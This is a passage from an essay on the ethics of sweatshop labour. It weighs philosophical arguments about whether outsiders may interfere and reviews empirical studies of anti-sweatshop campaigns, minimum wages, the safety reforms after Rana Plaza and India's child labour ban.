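Zwolinski argues that outsiders shouldn't take such a job away, partly because closing the factory would go against the worker's preference. Stopping the mugger's victim from handing over the wallet would likewise go against the victim's preference. He also imagines a kidnapper who locks someone in a basement, asks which of two meals she wants, and gives her the other one. She never had a fair range of options, but ignoring her preference wrongs her further.

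The other reason is autonomy, and it would apply even if outsiders knew better than she did what was good for her. We may not force a neighbour to give up his religion, even if he would be happier without it. Zwolinski thinks that choices about how to survive, or how to keep one's children in school, are just as central to a person's life. On his view, outsiders may try to talk the woman out of the job, or hire her away to a better factory next door, but they may not ban the job. He is also suspicious of laws that have the same effect indirectly, such as a minimum wage so high that the factory closes.

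How much a worker loses depends on what else she can do. *No Sweat?* (Mahmood and Powell, 2024) collects press reports of wages at 62 sweatshops in 14 countries. Assuming a 60-hour week, average pay was above $6.85 a day, adjusted for local prices, in every country except Bangladesh and India. In those two it was about $5.80, but nearly nine people in ten there lived on less than $6.85. As Mahmood and Powell acknowledge, these comparisons make factory pay look better than it is for a worker with children to feed. In the Ethiopian trial, people with a factory job offer earned about the same as people without one, so most workers at those firms might have lost little if the firms had closed.

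The argument from preferences shows that the woman is worse off if her job disappears and nothing replaces it, but not that she would be worse off under a rule that made her employer pay more.

### A wrong that others should permit

Faraci argues that someone can think the $3 wage is wrong and still agree that nobody should close the factory, because the employer and outsiders have different options. The employer can offer $5, offer $3 or hire nobody. An outsider who can't make the employer pay more can only choose between the $3 job and no job, and the woman is better off with the $3 job.

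Faraci supports this with a case from Powell and Zwolinski, in which someone will let a drowning swimmer onto their boat only for $10,000. If nobody else can reach the swimmer, onlookers should let the deal go ahead, though demanding the money is still wrong. By contrast, most people think others should stop a surgeon who would kill one patient to save five.

Harb and Leland reach a similar conclusion, even though they think exploitation harms people. In *Exploiting disadvantage as causing harm*, they say that a regulator who can force a rich country to trade on fair terms may do so if the force is necessary and proportionate. A regulator who can only choose between unfair trade and no trade may permit the unfair trade, or even encourage it, to prevent the greater harm of worse poverty. Layla couldn't use this excuse for underpaying Adam, because she was the one refusing better terms.

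Both views allow outsiders to do more when they can get the woman a better deal. Faraci only assumes they can't, and accepts that critics may find this unrealistic. His principle against forcing people to do what they are free not to do also doesn't seem to rule out a minimum wage, since an employer who dislikes it is still free to hire nobody.

Employers also have good reason to encourage the belief that nothing better is possible. If a government backs down whenever an employer threatens to leave, even employers who would do very well by staying will threaten to leave.

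### What interference might achieve

The woman can't hold out for $5 an hour when thousands of her neighbours would take $3, but the government can set a minimum wage of $5. She then gains $2 an hour if the factory stays and loses $1 if it closes, so on average the workers gain as long as the chance of closure is below two in three. But losing that $1 would take her back to bare subsistence, so a cautious government would want the chance of closure to be much lower than that.

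A minimum wage may also protect other workers, if Kates is right that anyone who accepts too little weakens everyone else's position. In that case Zwolinski's comparison with religion is weaker, because his argument is strongest for choices that mainly affect the person making them. The law then works as if all 10,000 people who want the jobs had agreed not to undercut each other. But if the factory responds by cutting its workforce from 200 to 150, then 50 people lose their jobs because of the others' raise.

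Finally, stopping the trade might weaken an injustice that the trade helps sustain. Suppose a ban is meant to press the powerful families into returning the workshops, which would be worth $40 million a year to the townspeople. Closing the factory costs its workers $400,000 a year. Counting only money, a year's closure is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 100 chance of bringing the return forward by a year. If closing one factory changes the odds by only 1 in 10,000, the workers lose 100 times what the townspeople can expect to gain. Even if the odds were good, 200 workers would bear the loss for the benefit of 10,000 people, so whoever imposes the ban should replace their wages.

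### Campaigns and minimum wages in Indonesia

In the early 1990s the United States threatened to withdraw trade privileges from Indonesia over its treatment of workers. The Indonesian government responded mainly by raising the minimum wage, which more than doubled in real terms between 1990 and 1996. Meanwhile, American campaigners were attacking Nike, Reebok and Adidas over conditions at their Indonesian suppliers.

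Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, tried to separate the effects of the law from those of the campaigns. They used a compulsory government survey of manufacturers, which covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. They compared foreign-owned and exporting textile, shoe and clothing plants in the districts the campaigners targeted with similar plants elsewhere. The table gives averages for exporting plants across the country, with yearly wages in 1996 dollars.

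| Exporting plants | Wage in 1990 | Wage in 1996 | Production workers per plant in 1990 | Production workers per plant in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, shoes and clothes | $623 | $886 | 404 | 766 |
| Other industries | $824 | $905 | 400 | 297 |

After allowing for other differences between plants, Harrison and Scorse found that real wages rose 20 to 25 percent more in plants targeted by the campaigns, with no sign that the campaigns reduced employment. The minimum wage also raised pay, but it cut employment of unskilled workers across manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points. Plants with fewer than 100 workers did not see this effect, partly because many of them ignored the law.

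Harrison and Scorse think the campaigns worked because labour made up less than 5 percent of the price of a Nike shoe, demand was growing, and the brands had money and a reputation to protect. They warned that the gains might be temporary, since Nike was already moving production to other low-wage countries.

Some workers probably lost out, since those whose factories closed got no share of the raise. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier version of the study, found that targeted plants were more likely to close, although hiring at the surviving plants made up for the lost jobs. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), reports lower investment, falling profits and more closures among smaller plants.

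Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, reanalysed the Indonesian data and found that activism did reduce employment at multinationals. Mahmood and Powell put the fall at 29.8 percent. Makioka argues that the earlier comparison was flawed because the targeted firms differed from the others in ways that affected hiring. Makioka instead compared the targeted firms with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of untargeted firms whose employment had followed the same path before the campaigns began.

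The two studies also measure somewhat different things. Makioka's figure includes jobs lost because targeted firms began to obey the minimum wage law, which Harrison and Scorse tried to count separately. The loss of 29.8 percent means that firms employed fewer people than they would have without the campaigns, so their workforces could still have grown. Harrison and Scorse called the campaigns a "win-win", and Makioka's result makes that hard to accept. The finding that wages rose looks more secure than the claim that the gains came without job losses.

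### Safer factories and fewer jobs in Bangladesh

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Many foreign brands then agreed to buy only from factories that joined one of two safety agreements. The government raised the minimum wage, and buyers became warier of small subcontractors.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, 2023) compared garment workers with other workers, in districts with many export factories and in other districts, before and after the Rana Plaza collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large change, and wages rose by about 10 percent. But Grier, Mahmood and Powell (*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, 2023) estimate that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by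 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer garment workers by 2017. Powell has long argued against anti-sweatshop campaigns, but that isn't a reason to reject the estimate.

Both results can be true because wage surveys cover people who have garment jobs, including those who would never have got one without the reforms, but miss those who no longer have one. Suppose 100 workers in the woman's position each earned $3 an hour. If 72 of them got a 10 percent raise, they would gain $21.60 an hour in total. If the other 28 fell to $2 an hour, they would lose $28 in total. On wages alone, the group would be slightly worse off. The case for the reforms would then depend on preventing deaths and injuries, which was their main purpose.

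Mahmood and Powell also describe a study of Costa Rica by Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues. When multinationals imposed standards for pay and conditions on their suppliers, employment at those suppliers fell substantially. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that some low-wage workers gained but most lost.

### India's ban on child labour

Zwolinski's argument from autonomy isn't a reason against banning child labor, because children can't give the kind of consent that adults can. A ban may still hurt the children.

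In 1986, India banned children under 14 from working in certain industries and occupations, including mining, construction and making matches, garments and hand-rolled cigarettes. The law largely exempted farming and let families employ their own children in their businesses. Employers who broke it faced prison or a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees.

Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li explain in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation* (2015) how a ban on employing children could backfire. Suppose a family needs 60 rupees a day to survive. The parents earn 40, and two children earn 10 each. After the ban, employers expect to pay fines or bribes for hiring children, so they cut a child's wage to 7. The family now needs three children to work.

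To test this, they compared children aged 10 to 13 who had a brother or sister under 14 with children of the same age whose sibling was over 14. The first group's families were more likely to lose income if the ban lowered child wages. After the ban, children in that group became 0.9 percentage points more likely to work than the others, a 7.8 percent increase over the rate before the ban. A simpler comparison of children under and over 14 gave a rise of 2.6 points. Child labour was falling across India at the time, so these results mean it fell less than it would have without the law.

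Child wages also fell relative to adult wages. The effects were larger among poorer families, and in places where the banned industries mattered more or inspections were more likely. The last pattern makes sense if inspections made children more expensive to hire but were too rare to keep them out of work. Enforcement was weak even decades later. Between 2002 and 2008, more than 3 million inspections led to only about 8,700 convictions.

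The 2015 draft also found that families ended up with slightly fewer assets and ate a little worse. The published version, *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020), found no meaningful change in assets or calories, but younger children were less likely to go to school. So the case against the ban rests mainly on the extra work and lost schooling.

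The employers who broke the law and paid children less share responsibility for this with the government. In 1986 the government could fairly say that nobody had tested what such a law would do. A 2007 review that Bharadwaj and colleagues quote still found no study of the question that met current standards of evidence. A government that passes a similar law today with as little enforcement has less of an excuse.

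### Which result to expect

Mahmood and Powell cite Neumark and Corella's survey of research on developing countries, which found that minimum wages are more likely to eliminate jobs in competitive industries, and where the government enforces a legal minimum above what firms already pay.

| What outsiders do | Market conditions | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Press a famous brand to improve pay at its suppliers | Wages are a small part of the price, and demand is growing | Higher pay, with small or moderate job losses |
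| Raise the minimum wage and enforce it | Many firms compete, and profits are thin | Higher pay for some workers and no job for others |
| Make factories meet costly safety standards | Buyers can drop small factories or move orders abroad | Safer work for fewer people |
| Ban the work but rarely enforce the ban | Families need the income to survive | Lower pay, and possibly more of the banned work |

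Makioka's estimate suggests that even the first row may be too optimistic.

A $5 minimum wage looks right for the woman's employer, because the factory would still be more profitable than one in the richer town. But the workshop that sews shirts for a foreign brand would close unless the brand paid more for them. A government can't easily set a separate minimum for each firm. If it sets $5 for everyone, it should first press the brand to pay more, and it should support the workers who lose their jobs if the brand refuses.
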